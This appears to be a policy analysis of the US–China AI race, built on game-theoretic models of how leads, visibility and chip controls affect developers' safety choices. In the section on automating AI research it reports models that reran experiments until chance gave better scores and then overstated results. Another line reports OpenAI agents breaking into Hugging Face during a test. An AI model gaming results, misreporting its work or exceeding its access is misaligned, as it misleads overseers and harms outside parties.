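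Commercial motives are hard to separate from safety ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed the slowdown, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Slowing US companies equally while denying chips to China would help Anthropic keep its position against both domestic and Chinese competitors. The proposal may still be sincere, but a leader would have reason to make it even if it did not intend to spend any of its lead on safety.

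In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never explains how a small lead in AI models would become military domination, which also takes factories, energy and supply chains. He worries that "we must beat China" will become a reason to build unsafe systems faster. Shultz disputes the other part of Amodei's warning, that Chinese projects would run risks American companies are carefully preventing. OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. If American developers are not much more careful, losing the lead would reduce safety less than Amodei suggests.

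Opponents of a slowdown have used the race with China to support their case. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, written when American models were ahead, Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump's view that winning is what matters. He might accept a slowdown if the lead were two years, but an argument for winning, like the one Trump made in May for postponing his order on model testing, includes no threshold at which a lead is large enough to slow down for safety.

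### What would tell the explanations apart

Most of the 2026 cases have several possible causes. The explanations make different predictions about when a developer will take longer over safety.

| If caution comes from | Developers should take longer when | They should hurry when |
|---|---|---|
| A lead over China | Chinese labs fall further behind | A strong Chinese model appears |
| A lead over American rivals | No American rival is close | A rival is about to release a better model |
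| Fear of disaster | Incidents happen or tests fail | Safety methods improve |
| Commercial or legal risk | A lawsuit or share sale makes failure expensive | That pressure eases |

The restrictions on rented compute that begin to have an effect in February 2027 could test the buffer theory. The theory would gain support if some Chinese labs fall further behind and American labs then spend longer testing models, with no new incident to explain the change. The critics' view would gain support if American testing times stay the same, or if labs use their longer lead to train larger models.

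Researchers would need to know how long each lab spent on safety tests after training, how much compute it gave to safety, and what it did when a model failed a test. Release dates are a poor substitute, because a lab can delay a release while its own researchers use the model to build the next one. The evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could collect this information and see whether managers discussing a delay talk about China, an American rival or the model itself.

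The most revealing case would be a developer that found a serious fault in its best model just as an American competitor was about to overtake it, while China remained a year behind. By Amodei's argument, the lead over China would give that developer plenty of time to fix the fault. If it released the model anyway, the lead over China would not have been enough to get the fault fixed before release.

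## Whether rivals can see each other's capability

A developer can use a lead to be safer only if it knows that it has one. The result s = Δ/e assumes that the leader and the laggard both know the exact size of the lead. The laggard accepts defeat because it can see how reckless it would have to be to win. Stafford and colleagues also assume that each state sees the other's level of knowledge in every period. In practice, developers often use their best systems privately before releasing them, and Washington can only estimate how much compute Chinese developers have.

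### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues solved their model with private information, with public information, and with no information, where racers do not even know their own capability. For two racers with enmity e = 1 and a maximum capability μ of 2, the average risk of disaster is zero with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information.

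At e = 1 a rival's victory is worth nothing to a racer, so its payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety. If nobody has any information about capability and two racers both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and gets 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises only to about 55%, because capabilities are spread over a range of μ = 2. Its payoff falls to about 0.494, so it does better by staying safe. With n racers the equilibrium safety is μ/(en), capped at 1 (complete safety). Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this setting, since researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

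When each racer knows only its own capability, a weak one has a reason to take risks. Suppose B always sets its safety at half its capability, leaving the other half as its score. If A has capability x and chooses safety s, it wins whenever B's capability is below 2(x − s), which happens with probability x − s. A's payoff is therefore s(x − s), which is highest at s = x/2. A does best by following the same rule as B, so the rule is an equilibrium. The more capable racer always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is one third.

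Under public information the leader's safety depends on the gap instead. The table compares the two settings for a few pairs of capabilities.

| A's capability | B's capability | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 60% | 40% |

Public information about capability lowers risk when the racers are far apart and raises it when they are close. It raises risk on average because close races are more common than races between two weak competitors. At these values, the risk under private information exceeds 75% only when both capabilities are below 0.5, which happens 6% of the time. Under public information, it exceeds 75% whenever the gap between them is below 0.25, which happens 23% of the time. The difference grows as capability matters more. If μ is 10, the average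 risk is 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information.

The ranking can reverse when racers are less hostile and capability matters little. If μ and e are both 0.5, the risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information.

For chip denial, the rows with a wide gap matter more than the averages, because denial is meant to produce a wide gap. Under private information, A's safety is the same whether B's capability is 1.7 or 0.4, so a government that secretly weakened B would not make A more careful.

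### Decisiveness

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model by Armstrong and colleagues but let luck affect who wins. If k is a racer's capability minus its safety, A beats B with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m(k_A − k_B))).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random. A racer whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 88% of the time when m is 20. The model by Armstrong and colleagues is the limit as m goes to infinity.

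Decisiveness changes what happens in a tie. Suppose two racers know that they are equally capable and both choose safety s. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by εm/4, and winning is worth es more than losing. The cost is ε multiplied by the half chance that it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = 2/(me).

When m is at or below 2/e, level racers take every precaution. When m is infinite they take none, as in the earlier model.

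The table gives the risk of disaster under public information when e = 1. The figures for finite m come from solving the model's equilibrium conditions, not from the paper.

| Decisiveness (m) | Level racers | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 6% | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 55% | 42% |
| 20 | 90% | 76% | 50% |
| Infinite | 100% | 70% | 40% |

A known lead makes a decisive race much safer but adds little safety to a moderately decisive one. At m = 2 it makes the race slightly less safe. The leader still takes every precaution, but the laggard, which expects to lose more often than not, gives up some safety and wins 42% of the time when the gap is 0.3. The argument that a wider lead makes the race safer therefore holds only if small advantages usually settle the result.

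Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that no information is always at least as safe as private information. Whether public or private information is safer depends on m. In their example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer when m is below 6 and private information is safer when it is above 6. As m falls, taking risks brings less benefit, and two racers that can see they are close quickly become more careful. Racers that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because the weak ones cannot tell whether they are close behind or hopelessly far behind. Luck also lets these weak, careless racers win more often as m falls.

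The finding that openness is dangerous thus depends on an assumption that few real races satisfy. Even in the limit of infinite decisiveness, openness can add little risk. At the values in this example, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49% in both settings.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows how to build a technology and high when the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and the work had become secret and hurried.

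On this account, disclosure is safest early and most dangerous near the end. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result with a different model, in which verifying research slows the race during development but adds instability in the final "breakout" stage. Racers act on their beliefs about how decisive AI will be, so exaggerated claims that it is about to produce a winner could make them less careful.

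Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version of the model in which the loser's system can contribute to a disaster. Risk is then higher however much the racers know about each other's capability, because each racer benefits less from its own care and part of the danger comes from the loser, which is usually weaker and less careful. This version is closer to the situation with open-weight models, which can do harm whether or not their developer is winning.

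### A missile gap that ran the other way

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with races from the Cold War. In October 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By their account, he wanted the United States to think it was too far behind to compete. American officials could not check the claim, and the Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States built faster instead of giving up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

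The other cases fit the model too. The United States learned from the launch of the satellite Sputnik that it was slightly behind in space, and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear programme and had built six bombs by 1990 without setting off a race. Countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers, such as Argentina and Brazil, have mostly not tried to catch up.

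These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit. Sputnik and Khrushchev's boast also date from the same month and involve the same two countries, so it is hard to attribute the American missile effort to Soviet capabilities that officials could not see and the space effort to those they could.

The missile gap is still the closest parallel to the argument over chip controls, because the United States was ahead and did not know it. If American officials underestimate their lead in AI, they may rush unnecessarily.

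### Models that stay inside the company

Visibility matters even more when racers hold back only because their rivals do. In the pacing equilibrium described earlier, each firm goes slowly because it expects cheating to make the other speed up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* extends that model to firms that hide their work. A delay, L, separates building a new system from deploying it. Until deployment, the system is hidden from the rival, earns no money and creates no danger.

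Suppose both firms have been moving at the speed of safety research, g, and one secretly starts to race. Its rival doesn't notice for L units of time, and by then the racing firm has a lead of L(1 − g). The rival then races too but never closes the gap, so a firm gains more from cheating when detection takes longer.

Proposition 4 in the paper gives three cases. If the hazard of racing is below the lower cut-off, (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing at any delay. If it is above the upper cut-off, (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing at every delay, because racing is then too dangerous to benefit a firm even if its rival never responds by racing. Between the cut-offs, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay, L, is no longer than a limit, L*. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every delay.

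The table applies the paper's condition for L* to the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), assuming a constant hazard and treating one unit of time as a year.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest tolerable delay, L* | Hidden lead a cheater would gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 month | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 3 months | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 7 months | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | Any delay | Any lead |

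These months are not forecasts, since a hazard of 0.6 means a 45% chance of disaster in a year. They are more useful for showing that firms only just willing to cooperate need to see each other's work almost at once, while badly frightened firms can tolerate long delays.

The assumption that a hidden system is harmless until deployment is also doubtful. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test. If hidden systems were dangerous from the start, a cheater would face the danger before it made any profit, and pacing would survive longer delays than the table suggests.

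The paper recommends that firms reveal internal progress, for example by giving access to an outside evaluator such as the research group METR. Anthropic promised in September to do this. Evaluators at American companies would help those companies trust one another but would reveal nothing about Chinese companies.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a harsher version, in which a firm that stops can never restart and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the delay is too long on average, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. In their example, this happens when the average delay exceeds (λ − α + β)/(rα), where λ is the hazard and r the discount rate. At λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the limit is 15 units of time. With shorter delays both firms eventually stop, and in general very short delays keep them from going far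 beyond the point where they would have stopped with perfect visibility.

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms that distrust each other to stop. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. When news is slow, two sensible firms may be willing to stop on the same agreed date. When it is somewhat faster, each is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop, so the agreement fails. Only much faster news makes a firm willing to stop first.

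Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged" for this reason. In their example, though, the problem arises only if each firm thinks there is less than about a 12% chance that its rival is sensible, which is extreme distrust even for the United States and China.

### What each side can see in 2026

Chinese capability is unusually easy to inspect in one respect, because leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that in October Moonshot's newest model passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Since November 4 anyone, including American officials, has been able to download Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* and test it without spying or asking Moonshot's permission.

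Rivals still have to decide what to measure. By Raschka's measure, Kimi is about three months behind the best closed model, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a different index. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July, British and American government testers gave the earlier Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% for hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models. Officials could think the race close or the United States far ahead, depending on whether they looked only at general benchmarks or only at the hacking test.

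A developer can also choose to make its model look weaker. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. That is a welcome precaution, but it means a low score on hacking tests no longer shows what Moonshot could build.

Distillation has the opposite effect. A developer that copies a stronger American model may match its scores without being able to build the next generation alone, so the developer's scores can overstate how fast it could advance without access to American models. In a race model, the copier's position depends on whether it can keep copying, which benchmarks do not measure.

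Better tests would remove only some of this uncertainty. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes public leaderboards as often flawed and finds that companies disclose less about model risks than about model capabilities.

Unreleased models make a rival's capability harder to judge than weak tests do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and evaluate most advanced models, especially those used only internally. This affects both countries. Most leading American models have closed weights, so Chinese researchers can test them only through paid access, and they cannot test internal versions at all. When Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected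 organisations, outsiders learned that it existed but could not test it themselves.

Unreleased progress may be as large as the lead itself. If Moonshot were holding back a stronger model for three months and Anthropic were holding back none, the two would be about level. If Anthropic were holding one back for three months and Moonshot were not, the real lead would be about six months. An observer who sees only released models cannot tell these cases apart.

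The United States and China therefore fall between the private and public settings. Each knows roughly how capable the other was a few months ago but not how capable it is now, and this uncertainty matters most when a race is close and decisive. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy, which would push the two countries further towards private information as the stakes rise.

### Whether chip denial makes capability easier to see

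One good argument for chip controls is that a government can count chips even when it cannot test the models developers train on them. The *Closing Window* recommends that governments require their own developers to report hardware stockpiles, among other things.

The count is reliable for chips sold legally, because the January rule's tests and user lists give Washington a record of licensed H200 sales. When Washington refuses a licence, it loses that record, and if the buyer finds the chips elsewhere, officials know less than they did before.

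Smuggling makes China's compute hard to estimate. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom, which puts China's total between 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100-equivalents. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, China's research could be about a third faster at the top of that range than at the bottom. Rented chips widen the range much further because estimates of them are even less certain.

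A developer that trains on smuggled chips also has a reason to say little about how it trained its model, because details could expose its suppliers. Chinese companies have so far continued to publish weights under the controls, so rivals can still see what those companies can do. The controls have mainly hidden the companies' computing resources, and therefore how quickly they might improve.

Under the November rule on rented compute, American officials will learn which Chinese companies rent compute, and how much, if data centres apply for licences. But they will lose track of any Chinese customers that move to providers outside the rule's reach.

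Denial also gives both sides some common knowledge, because everybody knows that China has fewer chips even if nobody knows exactly what its developers have built. A small extension of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which they did not publish, illustrates this. Suppose two racers with e = 1 each have a capability somewhere between 0 and 1. Denial then lowers B's maximum capability, and both sides know the new maximum.

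| Most capability B can have | Risk if capabilities are private | Risk if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no denial) | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 55% |

When B's limit is 0.5, A takes more care if capabilities are private than if they are public. With a capability of 1, A's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.67. But B expects to face a stronger rival and takes less care. With a capability of 0.5, B's safety falls from 0.25 to 0.17. B also wins a third of all races, up from a quarter. These effects on safety roughly cancel. When B's limit is 0.1, B seldom wins, so A's extra care outweighs B's reduced care.

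This race starts even, so moderate denial also removes cases in which B would have had a comfortable lead and been careful. Because the United States already leads, the last two rows are a better guide. In those rows, further denial lowers the risk whether or not capabilities are visible, though the risk is slightly higher when they are hidden.

### When a leader misjudges its lead

A leader can overestimate or underestimate its lead. If it believes its lead is 0.6 when it is really 0.3, a better-informed rival with e = 1 overtakes it, and the risk of disaster is about 70%, as described earlier. If it believes its lead is 0.3 when it is really 0.6, it chooses a safety of only 0.3 and wins, but the risk is again about 70%, when it could have been 40%. The two mistakes are equally dangerous, but the leader loses the race only if it overestimates its lead. A government that cares about winning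 will therefore prefer to underestimate its lead.

Uncertainty about the lead has the same effect as pessimism. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 40% chance that its lead is 0.6 and a 60% chance that it is 0.3. If it chooses a safety level of 0.3, it wins in both cases, so its expected payoff is 0.3. If it chooses 0.6, it wins only when the lead is 0.6, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and the risk is 70% whichever lead it has. If it could see its lead, it would match its safety level to it, and the average risk would be 58%.

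*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that even a perception that a rival is months from a breakthrough could destabilise international relations, because governments would act on rumours instead of facts. Some of the people who estimate rivals' capability also benefit from alarm. American developers that want tighter export controls have a reason to stress how close China is, just as the US Air Force had a reason to give high estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

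This affects which kind of denial is useful. If denial raises the larger possible lead in the example from 0.6 to 0.7 and leaves the smaller one at 0.3, the leader still chooses a safety of 0.3 and the risk does not change. If it raises the smaller one to 0.4, the leader chooses 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. Under these assumptions, Washington would improve safety more by ruling out the worst case, in which China has far more smuggled and rented compute than anyone has counted, than by adding to a lead that American developers cannot confirm.

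## Whether the race has a finish line

How much a country should fear falling behind depends on whether it could catch up later. In most of the models so far it cannot, because the race ends when one side wins. If AI is instead an ongoing contest, losing a round matters less, so a laggard has less reason to gamble and a leader less reason to hurry.

### How the models end the race

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the racers compete once for a prize that the winner keeps. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck but keep the single contest. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, either state may win in any period, so a laggard has a chance until its rival succeeds. In other models, the racers must cover a set distance. Harris and Vickers's patent race ends when one firm has completed enough steps, and in Gan's model, labs compete to get from one level of AI to another. Fudenberg and Koh's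 model has no finish line, and its firms earn profits until a disaster stops them.

How a race ends affects whether a lead helps. Doraszelski (2003) contrasts memoryless races, where a firm's accumulated knowledge gives it no strategic advantage, with multistage races, where the laggard gives way to the leader. In a memoryless race, chip denial would help the United States only by limiting the research China can do now. In a multistage race, it could give the United States a lead that makes China give up. Real races can fit neither pattern. In Doraszelski's example, the company Celera Genomics started behind the Human Genome Project but beat it to a draft of the human genome in 2000.

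A fixed finish line can also let a leader relax. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner in the first stage at most. This is the closest any patent-race model comes to Amodei's buffer, because a leader sure of winning can go at the speed it would choose alone.

Whether the follower gives up depends on whether it can overtake. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower should drop out if the leader can ensure it stays ahead, even if the follower's chance of winning is almost as good. Copying American models can keep a Chinese developer close but cannot put it ahead. Chinese developers have not dropped out, so they presumably expect to overtake eventually or to earn enough in the meantime to make the effort worthwhile.

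### When the goal is near and when it is far

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines how the distance to the goal affects safety. Two developers each need to complete W steps. The first to finish wins a large prize, B, and each step also brings in a small benefit, b, from selling intermediate products. A careful developer pays a cost, c, at every step and moves at speed 1. A careless one avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed, u, but with probability p it suffers a disaster that wipes out all its gains. If customers find out that its product is unsafe, they refuse to buy it, and it earns nothing from that step.

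The developers tend to copy whoever in their population is doing better, so the more successful behaviour spreads. They do not work out their best strategy in advance.

The table shows a developer's average payoff per step. It uses the paper's payoff formulas and values from its main example (B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, u = 1.5), with a 60% risk of disaster and a 10% chance per step that customers find out.

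| Steps to the goal | Careful, careful rival | Careless, careful rival | Careful, careless rival | Careless, careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.0 | 60.9 | 0.84 | 30.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 1.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

With 100 steps to go, the prize is worth 100 per step and the intermediate products only 4. Each developer does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both were careful. With a million steps to go, the prize is worth 0.01 per step, and each developer does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. With 10,000 steps to go, each developer does best by making the same choice as its rival.

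Han and colleagues predict that whichever behaviour does better against an even mix of careful and careless rivals will spread. At these values, carelessness spreads if the goal is less than about 22,000 steps away, and care spreads if it is further.

When the goal is very near, only the prize matters. Mutual care is better for everyone if p is above 1 − 1/u, which is 33% when u is 1.5. But against an even mix of careful and careless rivals, a careless developer wins the whole prize half the time and shares it the other half, while a careful one shares it with careful rivals and gets nothing against careless ones. Care therefore spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3u), which is 78% for the same u. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development takes over even though it leaves everyone worse off. With more than two teams, the upper end of this range is higher.

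When the goal is far away, speed matters much less than the chance that customers or inspectors discover careless work. If the risk of disaster is also low, Han and colleagues argue that governments should encourage risk-taking, because excessive caution delays useful products. They conclude that a regulator needs to know only whether the race will end soon, not exactly when.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) varied which developers compete with each other. Careless development became less common when a few developers had many more connections than the rest, in races of both 100 and 1,000,000 steps. They suggest that regulators could concentrate on a small number of influential developers.

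The fixed-step model has no leader, but a simple extension shows when chip denial would help. Suppose denial slows a careless rival by more than a third, from a speed of 1.5 to below 1, so that a careful developer now wins the prize. With 100 steps left, that developer then earns about 100 per step by being careful and about 60 by being careless, so denial makes care its best choice. With a million steps left, care is its best choice even without denial, so denial changes very little. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack estimates, slowing a rival by a third would require cutting its compute by about 56%.

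In this model, the safety argument for chip denial is strongest near a finish line, and it also depends on whether developers believe one is near. Han and colleagues warn that talk about how close developers are to AGI could strongly influence the race.

### Races that never end

Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, models two firms that innovate repeatedly, with no final prize. A firm's position is the number of innovations it has made minus its rival's. A firm invests either when it is far enough ahead, to put its lead out of reach, or when it is behind, to regain the lead. In the model, competition is not generally fiercest when the two firms are closest.

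If chip denial pushed the United States far enough ahead, American developers might keep racing to make the lead permanent, which is a problem for Amodei's argument. Anthropic's favourable scenario, in which the lead is still growing, is consistent with this.

Laboratory evidence is more favourable to Anthropic's position. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, had people play research races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the set-up determine whether competition continues or one firm becomes an entrenched leader and total research falls. The players' strategies changed much less than the theory predicted, and most races moved towards entrenched leadership. An earlier version of the study, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), reports that investment was highest when rivals were close.

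A race can therefore produce a lasting leader without a finish line, and people do seem to try harder when the race is close. But the players chose only how much to invest, so the experiment cannot show whether an entrenched leader would take more precautions.

### What catching up does to s = Δ/e

A laggard's enmity, e, should be lower if its rival's victory won't last, because a laggard that expects another chance is more willing to let a careful leader win. At a lead of 0.1, lowering e from 1 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.5.

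The longer a victory is expected to last, the higher e is. Suppose that permanent defeat would be as bad as a disaster, so that e = 1, and that a laggard that catches up is as well off as if it had won. If the laggard has a constant chance h of catching up each year and discounts the future at a rate r, its e is r/(r + h), the ratio of its loss to the loss from permanent defeat. The table uses a discount rate of 5% a year. This extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues, which does not include catching up.

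| Average time to catch up | e | Safety at a lead of 0.1 | Safety at a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 20 years | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

Denial matters less when the laggard can catch up quickly. If catching up takes five years, the leader is completely safe once its lead reaches 0.2, and further denial adds nothing. If the laggard can never catch up, denial keeps adding safety until the lead reaches 1. Below a lead of 0.2, however, a given increase in the lead adds more safety when catching up is quick.

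Denial can also lengthen the time it takes to catch up, which is part of its purpose. Suppose it doubles the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but raises the average catch-up time from 5 years to 20. The leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though hostility in China has not increased. This happens because a longer-lasting American lead makes losing to the United States worse, which enters the model as higher enmity.

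In an endless race, the risk of disaster recurs with every new generation of AI. If each generation carried a 10% risk, the total risk after five generations would be 41%, about the same as in a single race with e = 1 and a lead of 0.6.

### The case for a finish line

The main reason to expect a finish line, given in Amodei's 2025 essay, is that AI can help build better AI and so turn a short lead into a lasting one. Rendall and colleagues call this possibility an "intelligence explosion".

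The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the estimated speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

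According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent speed-up in AI progress. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from getting even faster over the next year.

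The estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, and its calculation gives 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Either Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than the index showed, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster.

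A separate pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study tested only one narrow task with a clear measure of success, the kind of task on which AI helps most.

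Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

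To see what compounding would do to a short lead, suppose a developer's pace doubles each time it makes one year's worth of progress at the original pace, and a rival follows exactly the same path four months later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's progress (years at the original pace) | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 18 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 21 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.17 |
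| 22.5 | 4 | 2.17 | 1.83 |

The rival reaches every level of capability four months after the leader, even as the gap in capability becomes more than five times as large. The lead would become permanent only if the leader used those months to do something the rival could not undo, or if the rival could not follow the same path. Denying the rival chips could keep it from following if compute became the main limit on AI-driven research.

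The same arithmetic applies to China's recent lag, which on Raschka's measure fell from 130 days with DeepSeek-R1 to 64 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the frontier is now moving 1.9 times as fast, 64 days is equivalent to 122 days at the old pace, so the lead in capability would have barely shrunk. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the equivalent is 90 days. Two releases are not enough to establish a trend, but they show how a lead can shrink in time while staying fairly steady in capability.

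### Whether AI can do the research alone

Speeding up human researchers is different from replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading and 15% after the researchers allowed for slower training. It also seems to have borrowed from older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, then overstated their results. Newer models that had probably seen the human researchers' paper in training did better but still did not match the human method, so both finding an idea and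 carrying it out were difficult.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. Their conclusion is compatible with METR's estimate, since an assistant can double a team's speed without being able to work alone. But it makes a runaway lead less likely in the near term, because the work left to people limits the overall speed. If AI did four-fifths of the research instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, research as a whole would go only five times as fast.

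Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour. The article adds that progress could slow as tasks that are hard to automate take up more of researchers' time, and that compute could also be a limit.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds METR's evidence more alarming. He thinks it shows no strong diminishing returns, and that simple extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can fully improve itself (recursive self-improvement, or RSI). He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The most important disagreement here is probably whether the remaining human work can soon be automated, and one failed test in October cannot settle it.

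### The case against

Graylin argues that AGI, however defined, would be a rapidly changing set of technologies that rivals could copy, not a weapon that ends the contest. He points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025.

Turning a lead into military power also takes time. Graylin writes that the American military can take more than 12 months to approve an AI model for sensitive national security work, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China. He thinks the American advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless the United States was willing to use an untested system in an all-out first strike.

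The nuclear comparison supports his point about copying, but it is imperfect. An atomic bomb didn't help its owner design the next one, as AI may do, and the four-year monopoly ended partly because the United States did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. In the catching-up example, a four-year average delay gives an e of 0.17 and a safety of 0.6 at a lead of 0.1, so a monopoly that long would still leave some pressure to cut corners.

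Other researchers doubt that the finish line has disappeared. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because the best models, compute and talent are key to global dominance. He thinks good enough models will be available to every other country anyway. He describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models catch up with the frontier within months.

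Many of those open models are Chinese, so the same dynamic makes a lasting American victory less likely. Späth expects the future of the race to depend on whether companies can protect their best models from cheaper copies. If he is right, policy partly determines whether the race has a finish line, because ending distillation and closing the compute loopholes could give the winner a lasting advantage, which is what makes losing so dangerous.

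### Whether the urgency survives without the line

In *2028*, Anthropic argues that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It expects countries to keep competing over who has the best models, who adopts them fastest at home, who supplies the rest of the world and who stays politically stable through the change.

Yet Anthropic also says in the paper that the chance to secure a 12-to-24-month lead may not last. It calls 2026 a probable "breakaway opportunity" for American AI and expects a compute advantage to compound into a durable lead.

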